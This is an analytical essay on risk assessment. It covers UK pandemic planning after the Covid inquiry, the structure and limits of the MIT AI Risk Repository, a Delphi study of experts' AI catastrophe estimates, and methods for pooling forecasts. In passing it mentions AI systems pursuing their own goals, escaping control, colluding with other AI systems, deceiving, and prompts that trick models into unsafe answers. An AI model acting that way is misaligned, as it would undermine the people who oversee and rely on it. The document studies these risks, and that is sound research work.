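The government revised its assessment in 2022 and included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. Hallett welcomed the change but thought the work was unfinished, and she found no sign that the new edition dealt with interconnected risks. She recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios altogether. She also wanted the Cabinet Office, rather than a lead department, to take charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country.

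In its reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario. It said that departments already had to write several scenarios, that the assessment presented them separately where they called for very different plans, and that the assessment had included an analysis of linked risks since 2023. It promised to make variations more prominent but kept the reasonable worst-case scenario as the benchmark for building general capabilities. There is a practical case for this, since planners must choose a definite size for a stockpile. But departments may still base their spending on the benchmark even after writing the variations.

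More promisingly, the health department is organising its new plans by how diseases spread, starting with respiratory infections and continuing with diseases spread by mouth, by blood or sex, by contact, and by carriers such as insects. These categories are closer to the decisions planners face, because the way a disease spreads largely determines how to interrupt its transmission. Planners still need several scenarios, though. Influenza and Covid-19 are both respiratory diseases, so a respiratory plan written with only influenza in mind could repeat the old mistake.

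The government has also tried to bring in more outside criticism. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include the regular use of red teams, groups from outside government that challenge official assumptions. In a July 2025 progress update, the UK Government (2025) reported that five expert groups were already reviewing risks and that it would try out red teams that autumn. It had kept lead departments, but the Cabinet Office now shared leadership on each of the gravest risks. It had also begun work with the academy on a trial of the preparedness approach, which it had promised to carry out by 2026. It planned to start a wider review of its method in late 2025.

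In that update the government marked two of the inquiry's ten recommendations as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. In January 2026 the Scottish Government was still reporting on its own work on the same recommendation (*UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). The UK government now records its progress on a public dashboard, the *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), where "closed" means that it has fully carried out a recommendation. The full assessment remains classified, so outsiders still can't check whether the new scenarios have changed what departments buy, build or rehearse.

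## The AI Risk Repository: 1,725 risks in 24 subdomains

Unlike Britain's full assessment, the AI Risk Repository is public, so anyone can see what went into each category. A team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland released the first version in August 2024. At the time, people working on AI risk used different words for the same problem, and a single word such as "privacy" could refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gathered 74 published frameworks of AI risks, copied 1,725 entries from them, and sorted the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

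Most of the entries are categories and subcategories from earlier frameworks, such as "Privacy risks", rather than scenarios. The repository therefore clusters the results of earlier clustering. If a framework had merged a dozen scenarios under one heading, only the heading and its description could enter the repository.

### How the compilers built the categories

The initial search produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers used software that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising records to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 and stopped once they had met a set of conditions, one of which was 50 irrelevant records in a row. This saved a lot of reading, but a ranking error can hide a relevant paper. For example, a software bug placed one of four papers the team already knew to be important several thousand records down the queue. A second model found it almost at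 once. The search yielded 43 frameworks, and by December 2025 the compilers had added 31 of another 122 documents people recommended.

The AI Risk Repository excluded frameworks that dealt with a single industry, place or kind of risk. A detailed classification of engineered pandemics might therefore not qualify, no matter how severe the outcomes it described.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers start with the published taxonomy that best suits their purpose and sort a sample of entries into it. They then look for themes among the entries that don't fit, revise the categories and sort again. Slattery's team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and 20 narrower kinds of risk. One researcher sorted 100 entries, then another 100, then the remaining 577 in the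 first version of the database. The team revised the categories after each round.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of sorted entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% |

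The method is faster than building a taxonomy from scratch, but the compilers acknowledge that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens". The first six domains still closely follow Weidinger's six areas. Many of the risks that her team's taxonomy lacked, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals or fail in unfamiliar conditions, went into a new seventh domain, which is now the largest. This domain partly serves as a residual category, even though it has a proper name.

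The second draft had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight. The third draft dropped it, and these weapons now share a subdomain with cyberattacks and mass harm, in the domain for malicious actors. Slattery and colleagues accept that such a weapon could also malfunction or escape control without any malicious person involved, but they attribute most of the risk to deliberate human decisions. The subdomain totals don't show how many entries describe accidents with autonomous weapons.

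### From a sentence to a code

One entry comes from a 2024 survey of language-model risks, in which Cui and colleagues warn that the software toolchain developers use to build a model "is complex and could bring threats to the developed LLM" (large language model). Coders worked from the wording and tried not to guess what the writers had meant.

The entry received one code for who causes the risk and another for its subject. The cause was coded as "other", because either people or an AI system could exploit the tools. The subject code placed toolchain weaknesses in "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", a subdomain of privacy and security that also covers flaws in graphics chips, attacks on the networks used for training, and prompts that trick a model into giving unsafe answers.

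The subject code is sensible, but someone who sees only the subdomain totals will probably picture an attacker, because 75% of the entries describe intentional acts and 78% attribute the risk to humans. Weaknesses in a toolchain can also arise by accident. A flaw in a widely used code library could leak private data or make a medical system unreliable too, and those effects belong to other subdomains.

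### The entries that did not fit

The AI Risk Repository assigns 1,506 of its 1,725 entries (87%) to a subdomain. The other 219 lacked the detail needed to classify them or did not meet its definition of an AI risk, which was the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI.

Slattery and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for their separate taxonomy of causes, which fit 1,480 entries. Of the 245 left over, 136 contained too little information about the cause and 87 did not describe a risk. For example, an entry labelled "Governance - Regulation" contained a topic but no explanation of how regulation could do harm. Others were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

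Leaving out a bare topic heading loses little information, but damage to political and economic institutions could include some of the worst outcomes in the database. A scheme that requires detail may favour familiar risks over unprecedented ones, because writers can describe familiar risks precisely.

The domain percentages cover only the classified entries, so a reader of the totals won't notice that 219 are missing. That is more than the privacy and security domain has (about 196). An "unclassified" row in the table would have shown how many were missing.

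### A separate taxonomy for causes

Some of the 74 frameworks classified harms, while others classified the ways in which harm comes about. The compilers could not fit both into one scheme, so they built a causal taxonomy alongside the domains. They started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, which described eight paths to dangerous AI. After three rounds of revision, they had three questions with three possible answers each:

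| Question | Answers and their shares |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

These codes partly make up for single-label coding, because a reader can count them across all seven domains. Intentional human acts after deployment, for example, account for 18% of entries. But the three questions don't identify the mechanism, so a reader can't use them to count the risks that involve competitive pressure or a faulty toolchain.

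For the first question, the answer "other" also combines risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI with risks whose cause is ambiguous or unstated. An earlier draft had separated these into "both" and "unclear". Its example of "both" was an AI that people program to seek independence and that then starts to improve itself. Its example of "unclear" was "AI becomes dangerous". Each of these examples would be "other" under the final scheme, although only the first describes a specific chain of events.

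The compilers merged these answers into "other" because most clearly described risks named either a human or an AI, and three options were simpler to use. But the merger loses detail where interaction between humans and AI matters most. In the subdomain for loss of human agency, which concerns people handing decisions to machines, half the entries are coded "other", and readers can't tell from the code how many describe a real interaction and how many are vague. Slattery and colleagues say that existing frameworks rarely explained such interactions, so some of the detail was missing before they began. Restoring "both" as an option would preserve the detail those frameworks did include.

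### Overlapping domains, single labels

Slattery and colleagues write that their domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span several. Their coders still put each risk in the single most relevant category, so each risk counts toward only one category's total.

The AI Risk Repository gives an example of overlap between domains: disinformation that people create with AI, which fits both misinformation and malicious use. The coding rule assigns deliberate falsehoods to malicious use and accidental ones to misinformation. Misinformation is therefore the smallest domain, with 5% of entries. The subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale holds another 6%, so counting its entries in both domains would roughly double the misinformation total. In the causal taxonomy, an entry that fits two answers instead becomes "other".

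For some uses, the single label does no harm. The compilers suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design, and a team that considers the same risk under two headings loses only a little time. The single label causes problems when someone counts entries or assigns each risk to one person.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for AI agents at work and compares it with two others, including the repository's. In the test, 26 workers each classified five risks by picking the single best category in each taxonomy or "no good fit". With the repository's seven domains, 52% of all choices went to AI system safety, failures and limitations, a domain that holds 26% of the sorted entries in the database.

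The workers were able to place between 96% and 98% of the risks in each of the three taxonomies. A category can therefore be easy to apply and still give little information about the risks in it. The test favoured the rival taxonomy because every risk involved an AI agent in a workplace, which is the subject La Malfa and colleagues designed that taxonomy to cover. Even so, an organisation that files half its risks under one heading will need a further level of detail.

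### Causes among the harms

The repository has two taxonomies, meant to keep causes apart from harms, but its domains still mix them. Environmental harm and unfair discrimination are harms, competitive dynamics and governance failure are causes, and dangerous capabilities are properties of an AI system that people or the system itself might use to do harm. A family doctor in La Malfa's test had this problem when she classified a case in which an AI agent prescribed the wrong medication. She found that the domains emphasised the technical failure over the danger to the patient.

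Suppose an entry describes a race between two countries in which one hurriedly releases an AI system that attacks the other's power grid. The rule allows a coder to choose only one category for it, although three would be correct: one for the cause (competitive dynamics), one for what the system can do (dangerous capabilities) and one for what happens (cyberattacks and mass harm).

This makes the size of a causal subdomain hard to interpret. Competitive dynamics holds 1% of the sorted entries, but that counts only entries whose main subject coders considered to be competition, and leaves out those where it plays a smaller part. Giving a cross-cutting mechanism its own category, as the repository does, makes it visible, but measuring how many entries it plays a part in would take a separate label on each of them.

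*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from a firm that audits AI systems, separates risks from the mechanisms that can produce them. It lists each risk once, with its mechanisms underneath. For example, it lists three ways a model may leak personal data: revealing something a user has just typed, repeating something from its training data, or passing one customer's information to another.

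Auditors can then test each mechanism and see which ones they have not tested. Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply their method to published test results for the first mechanism in an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed the data in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three. The average of 45% would hide the difference between 0% and 84%, so their method grades the system on its worst result. They have not yet designed a test for leaks between customers, but they keep that mechanism on the list so that the gap is visible.

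The repository lists causes alongside harms, which is defensible because planners can act on causes. A government can address weak regulation before it knows exactly which harm will follow, so governance failure belongs on its checklist. The mixture is more of a problem when people compare subdomains, because a harm and one of its causes are not separate shares of the total risk.

### Would another coder agree?

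The compilers tested their agreement on which documents to include, and two reviewers made the same decision on 21 of 23 trial records. A single reviewer then sorted each entry into categories, discussing it with the team where relevant. The compilers acknowledge as a limitation that they have not formally tested whether people outside the team would choose the same categories.

Coding errors would distort the counts for the smallest subdomains most. If coders misplaced 10% of the 1,506 entries and scattered them evenly across the other subdomains, a subdomain that should have 120 entries would have about 114, while one that should have three would have about nine. In practice, coders are more likely to misplace an entry in a neighbouring subdomain than a random one, so some small subdomains would gain far more entries than others.

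The closest evidence on agreement comes from a study of different categories. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios, each intended to illustrate one of 12 ways AI can fail, such as hallucination or malicious use. They showed each scenario to four of eight specialists in responsible AI. The specialists chose the failures that best explained the scenario, then read the researchers' explanation and rated how much they agreed with it.

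At least three of the four specialists agreed with the explanation for 21 of the 24 scenarios. Of the other three scenarios, the researchers moved two to a different category and kept one in its original category after discussion. They also added a second plausible category to four of the 21, because at least three specialists had initially chosen it. The remaining 17 scenarios (71% of the total) had neither a dispute nor a second category.

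One of the four concerned a chatbot that cited nonexistent precedents in a letter contesting a parking ticket. The researchers had written it to illustrate a lack of openness about what the system can do, but it could equally illustrate hallucination. Both scenarios for "unanticipated use" also needed another category. One specialist said it is hard to call any use of a general-purpose chatbot unanticipated.

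This task was easier than coding the repository, because the researchers had written each scenario to fit a category, while the repository's coders worked with text written for other purposes. The specialists also rated their agreement after reading an argument for the expected answer, which may have persuaded some of them. If trained people still saw a second category in scenarios designed for one, always requiring a single label will discard real information.

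### What the frameworks cover

Slattery and colleagues coded the frameworks to the same 24 subdomains, so they could compare what each one left out. The comparison uses 72 of the 74 frameworks because two had no codable risks. They covered an average of 8 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. A company that relies on a single published framework will probably miss most of the subdomains that the others cover.

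A low score isn't necessarily a fault. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, covers only two subdomains because it focuses on the most severe dangers. The score also depends on how finely the repository divides a subject. Malware, biological weapons and nuclear weapons share one subdomain, so a framework that covers all three in depth gets the same credit as one that only mentions malware.

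| Subdomain | Share of sorted entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |
| AI welfare and rights | Under 1% | 3% |

The two columns can rank subdomains in opposite orders. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, have more entries than competitive dynamics but appear in a third as many frameworks. A few writers divided multi-agent risks into many entries, while many others mentioned competition briefly.

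These figures measure how much attention writers have given a subject, not how important it is. They also count some writers more than once. The repository includes three frameworks by Weidinger and colleagues, two of which cover 13 subdomains each. Counting successive versions of one team's work as separate frameworks makes agreement across the repository look stronger than it is.

The compilers recorded no likelihood or severity for any entry, nor how one risk might affect another. An entry about students submitting AI-written essays therefore counts as much as one about biological weapons. Slattery and colleagues call for researchers to assess likelihood and severity next. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, one of the compilers, Neil Thompson, said the team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk and overlooked others of similar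 importance. The counts can show which risks get the most attention, but someone has to judge their importance separately.

Frequency and severity diverge widely in La Malfa's data. The researchers had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of AI agents going wrong in particular job tasks and rate the severity of each. The gradual loss of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3% of the scenarios, and almost none of these were rated critical. Risks to the functioning of society made up 0.4%, and 68% of them were rated critical. Ranking the categories by size would therefore put the most severe one near the bottom. La Malfa and colleagues attribute its small size to their method, which asked about individual tasks. The severity ratings came from a model, so they are weak evidence about the real world.

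### How multi-agent risks gained a subdomain

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. The compilers added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The first version had 23 subdomains, and Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) still gives that number. The compilers added the 24th, for multi-agent risks, during 2025.

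The new subdomain draws heavily on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. The report distinguishes three kinds of failure. AI systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems may collude when people don't want them to. In one test of coordination, driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. They all had the same goal of clearing a path, but they blocked the traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

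None of the 56 frameworks in the database at the end of 2024 has an entry in this subdomain, and the five that do were all added in 2025. The subject may have been new to the literature, or coders may have placed earlier examples elsewhere. Either way, if the taxonomy had been fixed, coders would have had to put the new entries in older categories, where it would have been hard to see what they had in common.

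The AI Risk Repository set no minimum number of mentions for a subdomain, which helped minority views. Multi-agent risks got a subdomain with mentions in five frameworks, and AI welfare, the risk that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, got one with mentions in two. A rule that dropped any subject found in fewer than 10% of frameworks would have removed both.

The subdomain preserves the subject of Hammond and colleagues' report but little of its structure. The report identifies seven conditions that make the three failures more likely, such as poor information and small errors that spread through a network. The repository now gives the failures and conditions a single code. In the coverage table, the report scores 1 out of 24, the lowest of any framework with codable risks, even though it supplied much of the subdomain's content.

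### A comparison built around the workplace

The repository's 24 subdomains are one set of categories for checking coverage, and a different set reveals different gaps. La Malfa and colleagues derived 15 categories from their generated scenarios, 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from tests of AI agents. They then checked whether each category had a full, partial or no match in ten existing classifications, including the repository.

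Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten classifications, and physical risks in seven. Operational failures, such as an agent bringing a process to a halt, and strategic failures had no full match in any of them. Eight had nothing on operational failures, and seven had nothing on strategic ones. Erroneous actions, in which an agent misreads a situation or gives bad advice, had a full match in only two. Most of the others treated such errors as general inaccuracy in a model.

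The researchers designed the 15 categories themselves, so their taxonomy was bound to cover them best. A comparison against the repository's subdomains would probably have shown gaps in theirs. They also wrongly describe the repository as one of two classifications built specifically for AI agents, when it covers AI of every kind. Still, the missing operational failures are a plausible gap, because people who write about AI risk for governments and the public have less reason than a factory manager to think about a stalled production line.

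Their source material also limited what they found. They classified none of the language model's scenarios as geopolitical or security risks, and created that category only because of the real incidents. Starting from both job tasks and published frameworks is safer than trying to perfect either method, because the first can miss wars and the second can miss stalled production lines.

### Returning to the original entries

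The best reply to many of these criticisms is that the repository keeps the original entries. Its database is public, and the records include quotations and page numbers from the source documents. A reader can search for every entry that mentions competition, or check a code that seems wrong against the source page. Few of the exercises described so far have made their summaries so easy to check.

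Readers can recover the 219 entries without a subdomain in the same way. They can also tell real human-AI interactions from vague descriptions by reading every entry coded "other". These are about 20% of 1,480 entries, or around 300, which one person could read in a few days.

But the database omits scenarios that the original writers merged or dropped, unless they survive in the source documents. It also omits risks found only in excluded frameworks or in languages other than English. It doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and the 272 experts who later rated AI risks judged the 24 subdomains rather than individual risks.

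## A Delphi study of 272 experts rating 24 AI risks

The AI Risk Repository shows how often writers mention each kind of risk, but not how likely or how harmful they think it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts those questions, using the repository's 24 subdomains as categories. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. That average covers catastrophes of very different sizes, and it probably combines a few very high estimates with many low ones.

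### Three rounds and 100 points

The experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. They rated severity only for the categories they said they knew about, so environmental harm had 34 raters while lack of transparency had 163. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and one another's comments, and could revise their ratings.

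For each category, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Two of them give a sense of it:

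| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

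If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the instructions told experts to use the highest level that applied.

This format records more of an expert's opinion than a single best guess would. Someone who expects minor harm but sees a 5% chance of catastrophe can report both, whereas Tapio's panellists could give only a probable future and a preferred one. Saeri and colleagues also didn't require a minimum level of agreement on the severity ratings, so they didn't discard a view for being unusual.

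### The panel's averages

Saeri and colleagues ranked the categories by average severity on the scale from 1 to 5. These were the top five under business as usual:

| Category | Raters | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
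| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories under business as usual. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. It was at least 5% for all 24. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

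All these figures are averages of what the experts believed. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new panel at random from the actual raters and recalculating the average each time. The intervals show how much the average depends on who happened to take part, but not whether the experts as a group are too worried or too relaxed. The paper describes the figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A reader of MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, could easily miss this, because its headline finding is that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

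The averages may be too high. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also worry more than their peers. The paper cites forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the gap between the two sets of numbers reflects different questions as well as different people.

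### Scams and extinction on the same level

The catastrophic level, like the top impact level in Britain's risk matrix, has no upper limit, so it covers both the death of a million people and the death of everyone. It also covers a loss of $100 billion, which some experts thought was already happening. One wrote that financial scams using AI exceeded the "catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently by dividing $100 billion over the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries each lost a year's work, their lost pay would reach the catastrophic level even in a flourishing society. Experts who reason this way could give a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

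This matters most where a category contains several kinds of disaster. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. An expert commenting on it argued that cyberattacks using AI had already passed the financial threshold. Someone with that view could reasonably rate a catastrophe as almost certain, whatever they thought about engineered pandemics. A government therefore can't use the 21.0% average to decide how to divide its money between vaccines and network security.

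The average severity score hides even more. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an example in which a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Its score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The step from severe to catastrophic adds one point to the score, the same as the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. In the results, false information scored only 0.05 below dangerous capabilities, although the panel thought false information was much less likely to cause a catastrophe. The column with the chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to tail risks than the score.

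### One catastrophe in two categories

The categories "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" had the highest average chances of catastrophe in the table, but a reader can't add the two together because the categories can overlap. The weapons category covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, from an AI system that pursues its own goals or from an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, yet in their supplement they describe the taxonomy as designed to have categories that don't overlap.

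For two events A and B, the chance that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 21.5%. If the two never happen together, it is 21.5% + 21.0%, or 42.5%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.785 × 0.790, or 62%, so the chance of at least one is 38%. The categories share scenarios and both depend on how capable AI becomes, so the true figure is probably below 38%. Even the 21.5% and 42.5% limits are approximate, because the averages come from different groups of raters.

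The uncertainty grows as more categories are combined. Suppose each of the 18 categories above the 10% line had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If every catastrophe counted in all 18, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that the panel thought a catastrophe was likely overall. They did not assess this joint probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Asking the panel for the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe would have provided the total.

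Some categories cause others, which adds another kind of double counting. One expert raised their ratings for competitive dynamics because a race could lead developers to neglect safety and so cause severe harm elsewhere. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because other categories better captured its effects. A third called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own.

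These experts may disagree more about how to fill in the form than about the risks. Suppose two of them both see a 10% chance that an AI system rushed out because of competition will cause a catastrophic cyberattack, and see no other danger from competition. One enters 10% under both cyberattacks and competitive dynamics, while the other enters 10% under cyberattacks and 0% under competitive dynamics. The average for competitive dynamics is then 5%, which neither of them gave, and they appear to disagree about how dangerous competition is.

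In their comments, the experts described mechanisms that cross several risk categories. One panellist described a chain in which a few AI companies accumulate data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. Another thought that people could lose control over their own affairs through interactions among millions of AI agents. The form had no place to record links between categories, so the ratings omit them.

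### Pooling ten opinions

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. The experts' typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to give the top severity level. They disagreed more about risks with no history to learn from, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. An organiser's method of combining such answers can determine whether a minority view affects the result.

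Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The mean is 2.1%, and the median, the middle answer when all ten are in order, is 0.1%. A third rule uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the tenth root:

(0.001/0.999)^0.9 × (0.20/0.80)^0.1 ≈ 0.0017

This converts back to a probability of about 0.17%. The result is called the geometric mean of odds, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it amounts to taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

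| Pooling rule | Nine at 0.1%, one at 20% | Dissenter at 90% instead | Dissenter at 20%, one other at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0% |

The mean makes sense if one of the ten experts is right and nobody can tell which. The probability then has a nine in ten chance of being 0.1% and a one in ten chance of being 20%, which averages to 2.1%. The mean preserves the dissenter's influence, but one careless answer of 90% can also dominate it.

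Using the median assumes that an answer far from the rest is more likely to be a mistake than an insight. It limits the influence of careless answers, but it limits the influence of dissenting experts just as much. If a catastrophe would cause a million units of harm, the expected harm is about 21,000 units using the mean probability and 1,000 using the median.

The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same thing, with errors that multiply the odds, so that someone is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The dissenter's odds are about 250 times everyone else's, but under this rule they raise the pooled odds by only about 74%. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0%, unless somebody else has answered 100%. In that case, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows a convention that sets the result to 50%. Experts who divide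 100 points among five levels are likely to give some levels zero, so this rule would have been a poor choice for the Delphi study without some adjustment.

The rules give similar answers when experts roughly agree. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes chances of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives 75%, 5% and 20%. Averaging the two forecasts gives the last outcome a 12% chance, while the geometric rule gives it 10%. An organiser can also give some experts more weight. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats an expert's weight as a measure of how much to trust them. Letting people rate only the subjects they say they know is a crude version of this, in which each person's weight on a subject is either one or zero.

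Any average can also be too cautious. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that a large class of averages wastes information when forecasters disagree, because the result must lie between the lowest and highest forecasts. Suppose a failure starts with a 50% chance, and two engineers each inspect a different pump. The evidence from one pump alone would raise the chance to 60%, and the evidence from the other would raise it to 70%. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds are 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5, which is a 78% chance and higher than any average of 60% and 70%.

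Tests on ordinary questions don't settle which rule for combining forecasts is best for rare disasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled forecasts from three language models and scored them by average squared error, where lower is better. The median scored 0.197 and the geometric mean of odds 0.194, with margins of error of about 0.024. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging in log-odds kept the pooled forecast further from 50% when the individual forecasts agreed, but did not consistently beat a plain mean. If an event's true chance is 2.1%, a forecast of 0.1% is too low by a factor of 21 but adds only about 0.0004 to the expected score, which is one sixtieth of the margin of error in *ForecastBench*.

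### How divided was the panel?

Saeri and colleagues used the mean, so their 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone put the chance near 21.5%, or from one where most people put it low and a few put it very high. The width of the 95% interval helps distinguish these cases, because for an average it is roughly 3.92 times the standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by the square root of the number of raters. With 120 raters and an interval 9.5 points wide, the standard deviation is about 27 points. For weapons and cyberattacks it is about 29.

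The estimates varied widely. Estimates spread evenly from 0% to 43% would have the same average but a standard deviation of only about 12. A panel with three quarters of its members at 6% and the rest at 67% would roughly match both the published average and the standard deviation. Its median would be 6%, and its geometric mean of odds would be equivalent to about 13%. Many other patterns would also fit, but most raters probably gave estimates below the published average.

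MIT FutureTech's public chart shows how the panel divided its points among the five levels on average, so it preserves the average chance of each outcome but not how many experts gave that estimate. The wording in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* may mislead readers because it describes the bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although experts distributed points across the levels instead of choosing one. Someone could read 21.5% as the share of experts who expect a catastrophe, when it is the average probability they assigned to one. The page can also show averages for the seven domains instead of the 24 categories, which combines weapons and cyberattacks with fraud and disinformation.

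Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public. With each expert's ratings, a reader could calculate the median or check whether the panel split into opposing groups. But the data can't be used to compare the experts' views on bioweapons and cyberattacks, because the survey never asked them to rate the two separately.

### Risks that the scale did not fit

The repository gave AI welfare its own category, although few frameworks mentioned it. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale included harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and their comments showed that they found this difficult. Some rated the suffering of AI systems, while others rated the damage people might do by wrongly treating AI systems as conscious.

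One expert put the chance that AI welfare is not a problem above 99.999%, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might quickly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. On a five-level scale, such an extreme tail risk would be almost indistinguishable from a negligible one. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts, put its ratings in the supplement and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

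Overreliance on AI fitted the scale better, but it ranked 20th by severity and eighth when experts chose the three categories that most concerned them. Only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, while all 272 could choose any category as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their field that readily came to mind, or cared about harms the scale didn't capture.

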